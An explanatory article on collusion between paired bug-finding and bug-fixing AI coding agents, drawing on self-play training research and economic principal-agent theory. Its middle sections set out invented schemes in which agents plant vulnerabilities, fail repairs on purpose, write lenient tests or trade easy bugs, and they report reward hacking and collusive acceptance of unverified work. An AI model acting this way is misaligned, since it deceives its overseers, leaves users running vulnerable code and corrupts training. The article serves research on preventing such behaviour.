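# Collusion between paired bug-finding and bug-fixing AI agents

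## How bug-finding and bug-fixing agents are paired, paid and checked

Several research groups now run AI coding agents in opposed pairs. The red agent earns reward for finding a bug, putting one into working code, or writing a test that exposes one. The blue agent earns reward for code that passes the tests, which usually means repairing the bug. Collusion is a proposed failure of such schemes in which both agents gain reward through a strategy that undermines their designer's goal and works only because both take part.

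A single round can be small, and no person reads the code at any point. Suppose a function counts the days between two dates and passes all its tests. The red agent changes one comparison sign, which makes the count a day short. A checker, which is an ordinary program rather than a third agent, runs the tests and confirms that the altered function still runs but fails at least one of them. The blue agent receives the broken function and the test output and makes four separate attempts at a repair, two of which pass. Under the rules in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), each passing attempt earns 1 and each failing attempt earns 0. The red agent also earns 1 if a fix rate of one half falls inside the band that the designers chose as medium difficulty. If all four attempts had passed, or none, the red agent would have received a penalty.

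### Three ways to pair the agents

In some pairs the red agent searches existing code. In *P2Patch* (Tayebi, 2026), the red agent builds a working exploit for a known vulnerability, another agent patches the program, and the red agent then attacks the patched version. Across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the red agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one.

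*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired a red agent that searches for bugs with a blue agent that fixes them, without training either. The target was a pharmacy management website with ten known security flaws, running in an isolated container. The red agent probed the live site for up to 30 turns and wrote a report naming the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the root cause. The blue agent located the fault, wrote a patch, restarted the site and checked that it still worked, with up to three retries. The red agent then attacked again, and the cycle ran for at most five rounds. Both agents used the same model, gemini-3.0-flash, and started each round afresh, so only the state of the website carried over.

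A defence counted only if the attack failed and the service kept working. By the fifth round the pair had reached 90% on this measure. Huang and colleagues compared the pair with an ordinary cooperative team of agents, in which as many as 60% of cases were fake fixes, where the attack failed only because the blue agent had broken the service, for instance by deleting critical files. The red-blue version had none. The sample was small, with ten flaws in one application. The experiment also provides little evidence about collusion, because agents that neither learn nor remember have no way to work out a trade. Any coordination would have had to come from tendencies already present in the model they shared.

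*RvB* is also inconsistent about whether the contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. One passage describes it that way, while another sets a nonzero-sum goal, a hardened system. The difference matters for collusion because two agents in a truly zero-sum game have nothing to gain jointly.

In other pairs, the red agent is an injector, which puts bugs into working code so that the blue agent can practise repair. The date function above is an example, and *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does the same with whole code repositories. Engineers have long used mutation testing, in which they make small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. Unlike mutation testing, the injector learns which changes earn it reward. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues,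 2026) trains a red agent to hide a security weakness inside an otherwise useful code change, and a blue agent to review the change and catch the weakness.

The red agent can also write tests for code that the blue agent has just written. In *Code-A1*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), one model writes a program and another reads it and writes tests meant to break it.

### What the checker can and cannot decide

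A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Testers call the source of the expected result the oracle. It may be a reference program accepted as correct, a trusted test suite, or a written specification. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

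Even so, rewards are usually based on tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code as the main reward for program repair wherever a patch can be tested, but warns that security flaws often lack a reliable signal of this kind. In practice, the checker combines several conditions. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) accepts an injected bug only if the clean program passes the target tests, the altered program fails them, and the other designated tests still pass. A repair earns 1 if the patch applies, the target tests pass again and nothing else breaks; otherwise it earns 0.

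The AI Cyber Challenge awarded points for finding and fixing bugs in a contest rather than a training run. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held it for automated security systems from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system could earn up to 2 points for an input that proved a bug and up to 6 for a patch. The organisers had put most of the final's 63 scored bugs into the code themselves, so teams could not gain points by planting them. They also tested every patch against the proofs from all the teams, so a system could not rely on its own weak proof to certify its patch.

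Filtering can greatly reduce the number of findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft for six open-source projects. The companies turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports, so paying for each raw finding would have meant thousands of payments.

### How reward changes the agents

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked answers. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Many of the systems here use a version known as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes several attempts at the same task and judges each against the rest. An attempt's group-relative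 advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and the standard formula then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the blue agent makes four attempts at one bug and only the first passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The first reward is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives an advantage of +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

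Often the repair attempts in a group all fail or all pass, which gives the blue agent nothing to learn from. Liang and colleagues looked at 63 groups of four repair attempts on injected bugs. Every attempt failed in 47 groups and every attempt passed in 3, leaving only 13 with mixed results. Injectors are therefore rewarded for bugs of middling difficulty, which makes an injector's reward depend on how often its partner fails.

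In self-play, a model learns from tasks or opponents that it or its copies supply. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual form. A proposer makes a task, a solver attempts it k times, and a verifier marks each attempt 0 or 1. The solve rate, s, is the fraction of attempts that succeed. A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, provided s is strictly between 0 and 1. Under this rule, the injector receives 0.75 for a bug that the blue agent fixes in one of four attempts and 0.25 for a bug that it fixes in three of four.

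Setups differ in how much of a model the two roles share. Choi and colleagues use one set of weights for both and switch roles by changing the prompt, so training one role also changes the other. Liang and colleagues start the injector and the blue agent from the same model and then update them separately. Pahwa and colleagues give each agent a small set of its own weights, about 0.1% of the total, on top of a shared, frozen model.

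Self-collusion is collusion between two roles that one model plays. These roles share weights but not necessarily rewards. In Choi and colleagues' system, GRPO compares bugs with other bugs and repairs with other repairs, so the bug-writing role gets no direct reward when a bug it made too easy is repaired. The two roles do share tendencies, though. Pahwa and colleagues argue that when the writer and the reviewer of code come from one model family, the reviewer is least able to catch the weaknesses that the writer introduces.

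### Four ways a pair could cheat

Collusion is worthwhile for the two agents because of the joint gain, which is the change in their summed reward, less their costs, when they collude. At least four schemes could produce a joint gain under the right payment rule. The examples are invented, and few cases have been documented in trained red-blue pairs.

Agents can profit from trading easy bugs when each bug earns a flat fee. For example, the red agent reports a missing check in one function but doesn't report a serious memory error. The blue agent adds the check to that function only, leaving the red agent to report the same bug in three neighbouring functions. Both agents have to hold back for this to work. The software's owner pays four fees for one small repair, and the memory error remains unfixed.

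A pair can create its own work by planting bugs. For example, while repairing a login page, the blue agent leaves an input field unchecked where the red agent always looks first. In the next round, the red agent reports the bug and the blue agent fixes it. This requires the blue agent to plant the bug and the red agent to know where to look. The owner pays for a repair that should never have been needed, and users run a vulnerable program until the bug is fixed. An injector in self-play also puts bugs into code, but it does so openly for training, and no one mistakes finding them for a real discovery.

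The two agents can exploit a reward that depends on difficulty if the blue agent fails on purpose. Suppose the blue agent can fix a certain bug every time. Under Choi and colleagues' rules, the injector would incur a penalty for that bug. But if the blue agent spoils two of its four attempts, the fix rate drops to one half, and the injector gets the full reward as long as that rate is in the band. The blue agent gives up some of its own reward, so it needs something in return, perhaps easier bugs later. GRPO also discourages deliberate failure, because the spoiled attempts score below their group's average. The developer wastes training time on bugs that the blue agent has already mastered.

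The red agent can collude through lenient tests only if it writes the tests. For example, it might check only that a sorting function returns a list of the right length, so the blue agent's careless code passes even though it returns the items in the wrong order. If the red agent is rewarded for exposing faults, lenient tests reduce its reward, so the blue agent has to give it something in return, such as one obvious fault per program to find. This collusion harms people who treat passing tests as evidence that the code works.

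### Collusion and gaming by one agent

Much of the evidence relevant to these schemes concerns a single agent gaming its reward. A bug-finding agent with permission to edit the code can plant a bug and report it without help. A useful test for collusion is to replace the agent's partner with an honest one. If the agent still earns the extra reward, it did not need its partner's cooperation, and the behaviour is not collusion.

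Gaming by a single agent is well documented. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that automatically repairing exploitable test environments cut cumulative reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06% across 20 controlled GRPO runs on coding tasks. The coding agents had exploited the tests without a red agent's help. The fake fixes in Huang and colleagues' cooperative team look similar from the outside, though no reward was shaping those agents.

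A pair can fail without either agent cheating. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary self-play drifted toward bugs that were hard but unlike anything a programmer would write, and the blue agent got better at machine-made bugs and worse at human ones. The injector was rewarded for difficulty but not for realism, which is enough to explain the drift. Pahwa and colleagues report that a single red-blue pair collapses onto one strategy, after which both agents stop learning, and that the blue agent's training reward keeps rising once the red agent stops improving. It is therefore hard to tell from a reward curve whether a red agent has run out of attacks or is going easy on its partner.

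Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, came close to running the replacement test, using language-model agents that follow prompts and keep a memory but are not trained further. Two agents check each other's work under a rule that they may accept it only after seeing a complete log, which is always too long for their message channel. An episode counts as collusive when both accept anyway. Once a pair had settled into this pattern, Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped one agent's memory. The wiped agent never accepted, so collusion by that definition ended at once. Its partner still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, so it evidently didn't need the other agent's cooperation to continue. The reward was also given for each correct verdict, so each agent may have benefited separately from accepting from the start, and some of what Cahyono counts as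 collusion may be two agents independently breaking the same rule.

There are three main views of what to expect from trained red-blue pairs. One is that rewarding both agents for each bug gives them a shared incentive to have more bugs, which sufficiently capable learners will come to exploit. Wang and colleagues hold that opposed rewards and separate models remove that incentive, so each agent pushes the other to improve. Wei and colleagues warn that a capable red agent with enough freedom to design the tasks can get its highest reward without the blue agent's cooperation, while the blue agent learns nothing useful.

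## The view that paying both agents per bug invites collusion

The case for expecting collusion starts with what the agents earn from a genuine bug. Suppose, for illustration, that a software owner pays the red agent 10 for every bug report the checker accepts and the blue agent 6 for every accepted fix. Suppose also that finding a genuine, hard bug takes the red agent effort worth 8, and fixing it takes the blue agent effort worth 4. Each agent comes out 2 ahead, so the pair gains 4.

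Now suppose the blue agent plants a bug where the red agent will look. Planting, reporting and fixing the bug each cost 1. The owner still pays 16, so the pair keeps 13.

| | Red agent | Blue agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine hard bug | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 |
| Planted bug | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 13 |

The joint gain is 13 − 4 = 9 per bug. All of it is saved effort, because the owner pays the same fees in both cases. The two agents could also use the 12 units of effort that one genuine bug takes to plant, report and fix four bugs, and keep 52 after subtracting their effort. The owner would pay 64 in fees, and the software would be no better than before.

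Neither agent has a reason to betray the other, which is unusual in a secret deal. A member of a price-fixing cartel, for example, can win customers by quietly undercutting the rest. Working backwards from the last step shows why the agents differ. Once the red agent has reported the bug, the blue agent can earn 6 for a repair that costs it 1, and gets nothing by refusing. One step earlier, with the bug already in the code, the red agent can earn 10 for a report that costs it 1, and gets nothing by staying silent. The blue agent can therefore expect to clear 4 on a bug it plants, twice what it clears on a genuine one. Because both agents collect their fees on completion, each step benefits the agent that takes it, and the scheme needs no promises or threats of punishment.

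That makes the scheme easy to sustain, but it also makes collusion harder to distinguish from gaming by one agent. If the blue agent planted the bug, an honest red agent that came across it would still report it. If the red agent planted it, an honest blue agent would still fix it and collect the fee. In either case the planter profits with an honest partner, so by the replacement test it is acting alone. The scheme counts as collusion only when it depends on the partner's participation. For example, the blue agent might hide the bug so well that an honest red agent would need 8 units of effort to find it, while a red agent that had learned the blue agent's habits would need only 1.

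These claims are predictions based on a payment rule, not observations. The self-play systems described earlier don't use flat fees of this kind. The AI Cyber Challenge came closer to doing so, but under its rules the competing systems had nothing to gain from planting bugs.

Some evidence from simulations suggests that shared pay leads learning programs to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract*, Qi (2023) simulated two principals (parties who hire someone and set the pay) dealing with a single worker. Each principal used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. The more closely the principals' profits were aligned, the more they colluded, which raised their profits and weakened the worker's incentives. This fits the argument about fees, since paying both agents per bug also aligns their interests. But Qi's programs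 were choosing contracts for a worker, a much simpler task than planting and finding bugs in software.

### When the red agent earns from the blue agent's failures

Collusion is harder to sustain when the red agent's reward depends on the blue agent failing, because each can then gain at the other's expense. In the lenient-tests scheme, for example, the blue agent leaves one obvious fault in each program and the red agent tests only for that fault. Suppose each earns 3 per round this way. If one agent breaks the arrangement, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The red agent could do this by testing for every weakness while the blue agent still leaves its obvious fault. If both compete, each earns 1.

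These payoffs, also invented, form a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, an agent does better by betraying its partner whatever the partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner betrays it. Two agents that meet only once should therefore compete, as the designer wants.

Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that an agent puts on reward one round later, so that a reward of 3 in the next round counts as 3δ now. Suppose each agent goes easy until its partner betrays it and competes in every round after that. An agent that keeps going easy gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that betrays gets 5 at once and then 1 per round, worth δ/(1 − δ). Going easy is at least as good when:

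3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

An agent that betrays its partner gains 2 extra in the present round and loses 2 in every later round. At a weight of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

However, an agent may not be sure that its partner will go easy, and the threshold doesn't account for the loss from being betrayed. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe a stricter condition that includes this loss, for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to betray from the start or to cooperate until betrayed. With the payoffs above, their formula gives a threshold of 0.6. A related formula gives how confident an agent must be in its partner's cooperation for going easy to be worthwhile. At a weight of 0.5 the agent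 has to be certain, but at 0.9 a 6% chance is enough, because the possible gain from a long run of easy rounds is much larger than the loss from one betrayal.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in such games in the laboratory. By their seventh repeated game, people cooperated in the opening round 49% of the time when the basic threshold was met and 14% of the time when it was not. Even when the payoffs met the stricter condition, the figure was only 56%. Meeting the threshold therefore makes collusion possible but doesn't make it the likely result.

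From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of a further round from about 10% to about 90% increased cooperation by some 14 percentage points in players' first game and 61 points in their fifteenth. These players were people, so we can infer little about trained agents from the percentages. But a training run can contain thousands of rounds, and a short test could miss an effect that takes practice to appear.

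The calculation assumes that the partners stay together with no known final round. If both know which round is the last, either can betray the other in it without retaliation, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The calculation also assumes that each agent retains some trace of how its partner behaved, either in a memory or in its weights. Huang and colleagues' agents retained no such trace, because they started every round afresh and were not trained.

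Each agent must also recognise when the other has betrayed it. This is difficult in software, because a blue agent whose code fails an unexpected test may have been betrayed or may have made a second mistake. Retaliating against accidents breaks down the arrangement, but if the agent forgives every failure, betrayal goes unpunished. Wolitzky (2022) similarly concludes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the scope for cooperation in large populations depends on who interacts with whom, what they can observe, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

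Many training setups also score each attempt separately. An agent then gets no credit for the later rewards its restraint brings, so its effective weight on the future is zero and cannot reach the threshold. Whether learning can still produce the same pattern is an empirical question, which researchers have studied most closely in pricing algorithms.

### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

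The economic theory of collusion between a supervisor and the worker they report on began with Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in a journal in 1986. In its model, a principal hires an agent to do some work but cannot see how hard the agent tries. The principal therefore also hires a supervisor, who can see more and sends back a report.

In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. If no payments are hidden, the principal's problem is easy to solve. A flat wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the principal can encourage careful work by cutting the worker's pay as reported faults rise.

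Hidden payments between the worker and the engineer defeat this solution. The worker loses money whenever the engineer reports a fault, while the engineer loses nothing by leaving it out, so they can agree to report no fault and share what the worker saves. Tirole showed that in this example no reward, however large, will make the engineer report truthfully, because the two will always choose the report that earns them the most in total. The principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

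The result is deliberately extreme, and Tirole pointed out that it depends on the principal observing only delivery. If the principal can observe anything related to the parts' true quality, such as later breakdowns, it can tie the engineer's pay to that and give the engineer a reason to be strict.

Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French state organisations as evidence that such coalitions form. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and were poor sources of information about their own workshops. Tirole also argued that long relationships make coalitions easier to enforce, and that this may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. That fits the repeated game, in which collusion requires a lasting partner.

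In later models, the principal can pay an agent to be honest. The Nobel Prize (2014) background paper on Tirole's work describes one that he developed with Jean-Jacques Laffont, about a regulator and the firm it oversees. The regulator sometimes obtains proof that the firm's costs are low. The firm makes extra profit while the proof stays hidden, so it will pay the regulator up to that amount to hide it. The authority above the regulator can offer a reward for revealing the proof, but the reward must be larger than the bribe. The bribe can be any favour, such as a well-paid job later.

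The authority's other option is to make the secret less valuable by weakening the firm's incentives to cut costs. It can, for instance, reimburse more of what the firm spends, so that a firm with low costs has less profit to protect. This sacrifices some cost-cutting effort but shrinks the bribe the authority must outbid. Weak incentives may therefore be a sensible response to the risk of collusion, even when they look like poor design.

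Punishment can backfire for the same reason. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models an auditor who reports on a manager. In the model, a harsher penalty for the manager increases the bribe the manager will offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent, so the maximum penalty is not the best choice.

Laffont and David Martimort turned to collusion-proof contracts, which leave the agents nothing to gain from a side deal. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997) considers agents who can talk to each other and collude, but who each have private information that the other lacks. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) proves that a principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. Roughly, if the principal can work out what the agents would agree between themselves under some other contract, it can write that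 outcome into its own contract and leave them nothing to arrange. Even so, when the agents' private information is correlated, the best collusion-proof contract leaves the principal worse off than if the agents never colluded.

Private information makes side deals harder to strike, which helps the principal. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) studies a supervisor who has only a rough idea of the agent's costs. The supervisor has to offer the agent a deal without knowing how much it is worth to the agent, so some profitable deals fall through. If the supervisor knows the agent's costs exactly, the two act as one, and the supervisor's information is of no use to the principal. A supervisor who knows nothing is equally useless, so the most useful supervisor has partial knowledge. If this carries over to software, a red agent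 that can predict its partner perfectly would be a poor inspector, which is one reason to worry about a single model colluding with itself.

### How well the theory fits trained agents

The software's owner corresponds to Tirole's principal, the blue agent to the worker and the red agent to the engineer, with bugs in place of faulty parts. The match is closest when the blue agent loses reward for every bug the red agent exposes. The blue agent then benefits when bugs stay hidden, and the red agent can help hide them by writing weak tests. The red agent might also stop looking for bugs. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this case, with an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor.

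Tirole's theory is about hiding faults, so it fits flat fees per bug much less well. The worker in his model wants fewer faults reported, but a blue agent that earns 6 for every fix benefits from more reports. A pair on flat fees would therefore tend to manufacture bugs.

This difference also affects the remedy. Suppose the blue agent stands to lose 6 if the red agent exposes a certain fault. The blue agent would gain by offering favours worth nearly 6 to prevent that, so the owner would have to pay the red agent more than 6 for reporting the fault. But raising the red agent's fee also makes planted bugs more profitable. In the opening example, an increase from 10 to 12 would raise the pair's earnings on each planted bug from 13 to 15. Paying more for reports therefore can't prevent both kinds of collusion on its own.

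#### Evidence that can be hidden but not forged

Much of the economic theory depends on whether evidence is hard, meaning the supervisor can hide it but not forge it, or soft, meaning nobody can verify it. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that when a supervisor monitors effort and the evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. Sandeep Baliga showed that hiring a supervisor can still benefit the principal when the evidence is soft, even if all three parties can collude.

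The checker can run any exploit or failing test that a red agent submits, so the agent can't invent a crash. The agent can still hide one, because a report that it found nothing is difficult to check.

Planted bugs don't fit neatly into either category. The exploit works and the bug is real, so the evidence passes every check for forgery, but it gives the false impression that the bug was there before the pair began to cheat. Running the code therefore guards against made-up reports but not planted bugs, and the reassuring results about hard evidence don't apply to bugs that the pair planted.

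#### Favours in place of money

Economic models of collusion usually let the colluders pay each other. Trained agents normally can't, because the training program computes each agent's reward and gives the agents no way to transfer it. Designers can build in such transfers. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, one learning agent offers another contracts that reward it according to results.

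This rules out ordinary bribes but not favours, such as leaving an easy fault for the partner to find. Tirole expected most hidden transfers in organisations to be non-monetary. Favours are clumsy because the agents can't divide the gain exactly and often have to wait for a favour in return. The planting scheme avoids this problem because the owner's fees go directly to both agents, so neither has to compensate the other.

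Delay can still discourage the blue agent from planting bugs, because it plants a bug in one round and earns the fee for repairing it in a later one. With the example's numbers, it gives up 1 now for a net 5 in the next round. That is worthwhile if the next round counts for more than 0.2 times as much as the present one, well below the 0.5 needed for going easy. But if training scores each repair separately, it never credits the later fee to the planting, so the blue agent has no direct reason to learn to plant bugs.

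#### Effort that costs nothing

A human inspector would rather do less work for the same pay, but a trained agent has no such preference unless its reward penalizes effort, for example by penalizing long answers. Without such a penalty, the joint gain in the opening example disappears, because the pair receives a reward of 16 whether the bug is genuine or planted.

The incentive to plant bugs returns when success is uncertain. Suppose the red agent finds a genuine bug in one round out of four, and the blue agent fixes half of those. On average the red agent earns 2.5 per round and the blue agent 0.75, for a total of 3.25. If the pair can plant, find and fix an easy bug in every round, they earn 16 per round. Planted bugs are therefore attractive to trained agents mainly because they earn the reward reliably. Penalizing the agents for effort, which a developer might do to save computing costs,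 would strengthen the incentive, because genuine bugs take more work.

Trained agents also differ from employees in their attitude to risk, and here the theory is more encouraging. In *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, Faure-Grimaud et al. (2005) found that the principal's cost of fighting collusion rises steadily with the supervisor's aversion to risk. Tirole had identified that this cost is zero when the supervisor is indifferent to risk and the principal can observe an outcome that fully captures the principal's interests. The supervisor can then take on all the gains and losses from that outcome, including the losses from any bad work it covers up.

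A red agent trained to maximise its average reward is nearly indifferent to risk, and a developer can impose penalties on it that no employee would accept. In principle, the owner could remove its reason to collude by tying its reward to the eventual quality of the software, but that quality is hard to measure. If the owner relies on the same incomplete tests that the pair has learned to exploit, the red agent can still earn its full reward while the software gets no better.

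## The view that opposed rewards and separate models prevent collusion

In the earlier example with fees of 10 and 6, both agents profited from every bug. A designer can remove that common interest by making the blue agent lose whatever the red agent gains. The sum of their rewards is then constant, so no side deal can leave both better off.

### A contest in which builders paid for their bugs

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University tried this rule on people in 2015. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes their contest, which had three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first wrote a program to a published specification, such as a secure log of visitors to an art gallery. They then read each other's source code and submitted test cases that exposed bugs. Finally, the builders fixed the bugs that the breakers had found.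 Building and breaking had separate prizes, and most teams did both.

A test case counted only if the reference program, which served as the oracle, passed it and the target program failed it. The builder lost P points for each unique bug, where P was 25 for ordinary wrong behaviour, 50 for a crash that violated memory safety and 100 for a security failure. If N teams found the same bug, each received P/N points, so three teams that found the same security failure got 33.3 points each while the builder lost 100.

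The oracle could not tell whether two failing tests came from the same bug, so the organisers left it to the builders to prove that they did. If a single repair made several failing tests pass, those tests counted as one bug and the builder got the extra points back. A judge checked that the repair addressed only one fault, and this check usually took a minute or two.

This kept the work manageable. In spring 2015, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the oracle automatically rejected 15,314 of them. Builders answered 2,252 of the remaining 9,482 with 375 fixes. The judges rejected 30 of those fixes. One person ran the contest full-time, and two others helped with judging.

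Teams took part remotely and nobody could monitor their conversations, so Ruef and colleagues considered three kinds of collusion. Two breakers who shared their bugs would also have to share the points. A builder and a breaker would have no reason to help each other, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. Two builders might share code to try to win two prizes, so the organisers looked for copied code using judges, automated tools and tips from breakers. They said they could not detect two builders privately testing each other's programs before submission, but doubted that this would harm a contest meant to produce secure code.

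The claim about builders and breakers is a deduction from the scoring. Ruef and colleagues describe no check for builders who tell breakers where the bugs are, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that this never happened.

The deduction also assumes that teams care about points, but they were competing for prizes. A builder with no chance of a prize loses nothing of value when its score falls further. It could tell a friend where its bugs are, which would move the friend up the breakers' table. Although the points would still be zero-sum, the friend's chance of a prize would improve without reducing the builder's. Similarly, a breaker with no hope of winning could pass its findings to another breaker and submit nothing itself, so the two would not have to split the points.

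The rules did limit the size of such a gift. In the spring contest, a team could submit at most ten correctness bugs against any one program, and only one privacy violation and one integrity violation counted. Excluding crashes, a builder could therefore give a friend at most 450 points. Using a regression, Ruef and colleagues estimate that breakers scored about 2,400 points more in that contest than in the autumn one, so a single gift would probably matter only in a close race.

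The prize rules imply that such a gift was possible, but neither account of the contest reports one. Many builders did behave as if their points were worthless, however. Their fixes covered fewer than a quarter of the accepted bug reports in the spring, and the teams with the lowest scores mostly fixed nothing. When a builder skipped a fix, duplicate reports stayed in place, so the builder lost points and the breakers scored higher. Ruef and colleagues suggest that some teams were too far behind to win, and that others were taking the contest as part of an online course and had already done enough to pass.

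The organisers later offered prizes to teams outside the top three to give them a reason to compete for lower places. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), an extended account that includes a third contest, describes a $500 prize for one team drawn from fourth and fifth place. Participation in the repair phase didn't rise.

Zero-sum scoring also doesn't stop one side from cheating alone. In the third contest, a quirk in the rules let breakers pass off ordinary bugs as security failures, which were worth four times as much. According to Parker and colleagues, the organisers realised this only after the contest ended.

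The argument fits trained agents better than it fit the contestants. A reinforcement-learning agent is trained only on its reward, with no friendships or course credit to influence it. If that reward is zero-sum, the agent has no separate incentive to collude. However, the rewards in current systems are only partly opposed.

### Code-A1's two models

Wang and colleagues designed Code-A1 to solve a problem they expect when one model writes both programs and tests. They argue that if the model can see its own program, it will write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They call this self-collusion. The usual precaution is to hide the program from the test-writer, but the tests are then generic and miss the mistakes in that particular program.

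Code-A1 therefore trains two models. The blue agent writes several programs for each problem, and the red agent reads each program and writes sets of five tests for it. Each test has an input and a predicted answer. The checker runs the input on a reference solution and counts the test as valid if it runs, doesn't repeat another test in the set, and has the right answer. If only the answer is wrong, the red agent gets no credit for validity, but the checker keeps the test and substitutes the correct answer, so the red agent can't make a good program fail by inventing a false one.

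Wang and colleagues also keep a Mistake Book of past failures for each problem. When a program fails a test, the test enters the book with a count of its failures. Each later pass lowers the count, and the test is removed when the count reaches zero. The blue agent therefore can't earn full reward by passing the newest tests while reintroducing old bugs.

Let n be the fraction of new tests that a program passes, h the fraction of stored tests that it passes, and v the fraction of the red agent's tests that are valid. For a problem with no stored tests, the rewards are:

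blue = n

red = ½v + ½(1 − n)

Once the store contains tests for the problem, they become:

blue = ½(h + n)

red = ½v + ½ × ½(h − n + 1)

For the blue agent, n is an average over all the sets of tests written for its program. The ½ in front of v is the value of α, a setting that balances validity against difficulty.

As the program passes more tests, the blue agent's reward rises and the red agent's falls, but the validity term, which rewards the red agent for predicting test answers correctly, partly offsets this opposition. Suppose there are no stored tests, and the red agent writes five hard tests. It predicts two of the answers correctly, and the program passes three of the five tests. The red agent earns ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4, and the blue agent earns 0.6. If the red agent had instead written five trivial tests, all valid and all passed, both agents would have earned more, with 0.5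 for the red agent and 1 for the blue agent.

This is a weakness in the red agent's own reward rather than collusion by the replacement test, because the red agent would earn the same 0.5 with an honest partner. Hard tests earn a higher reward than trivial ones only when v is greater than n. Once tests are stored, the formula halves the weight on n, and v must then exceed ½(1 + n).

When Wang and colleagues set α to 1, which rewards validity alone, the red agent converged on trivial tests that were too easy to teach the blue agent much. This happened with two separate models. With α at 0, the red agent had no reason to predict answers correctly, and training became unstable. The middle setting worked best, and with it the red agent learned to find subtle faults. For example, one program had to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum. It passed the human-annotated tests,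 but the trained red agent found that the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 made the program list the same three numbers twice.

#### How much the separation adds

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with training on human-annotated tests and with a single model that played both roles but could not see its programs when writing tests. The scores below are average percentages over three coding benchmarks, and model sizes are in billions of weights.

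| Model size | Before training | Human-annotated tests | One model, both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scores higher than the single model at every size, by 1.07 points at the smallest, 1.48 at the middle size and only 0.33 at the largest. Either design gives most of the improvement over the starting model.

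The single model's tests weren't trivial either. Wang and colleagues measured mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs that the tests detect. With five attempts, the single model scored higher than Code-A1 at all three model sizes, for instance 55.57 against 53.14 at 7B. Code-A1 scored slightly higher on a combined measure because more of its tests were valid.

Code-A1 both splits the roles between models and lets the test-writer see the program. A further experiment at 1.5B helps separate the effects of these two changes.

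| | Test-writer sees the program | Test-writer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 56.95 | 55.00 |
| One model | no run | 55.88 |

When the test-writer couldn't see the program, two models did slightly worse than one. Letting it see the program raised the pair's score by about two points, so access to the code, rather than separation, seems to explain Code-A1's lead. The comparison is imperfect because the single-model version differed in other ways, such as running every program against every set of tests, and gaps of about a point may partly reflect chance. The store of past failures also contributed, since removing it lowered the score to 55.78.

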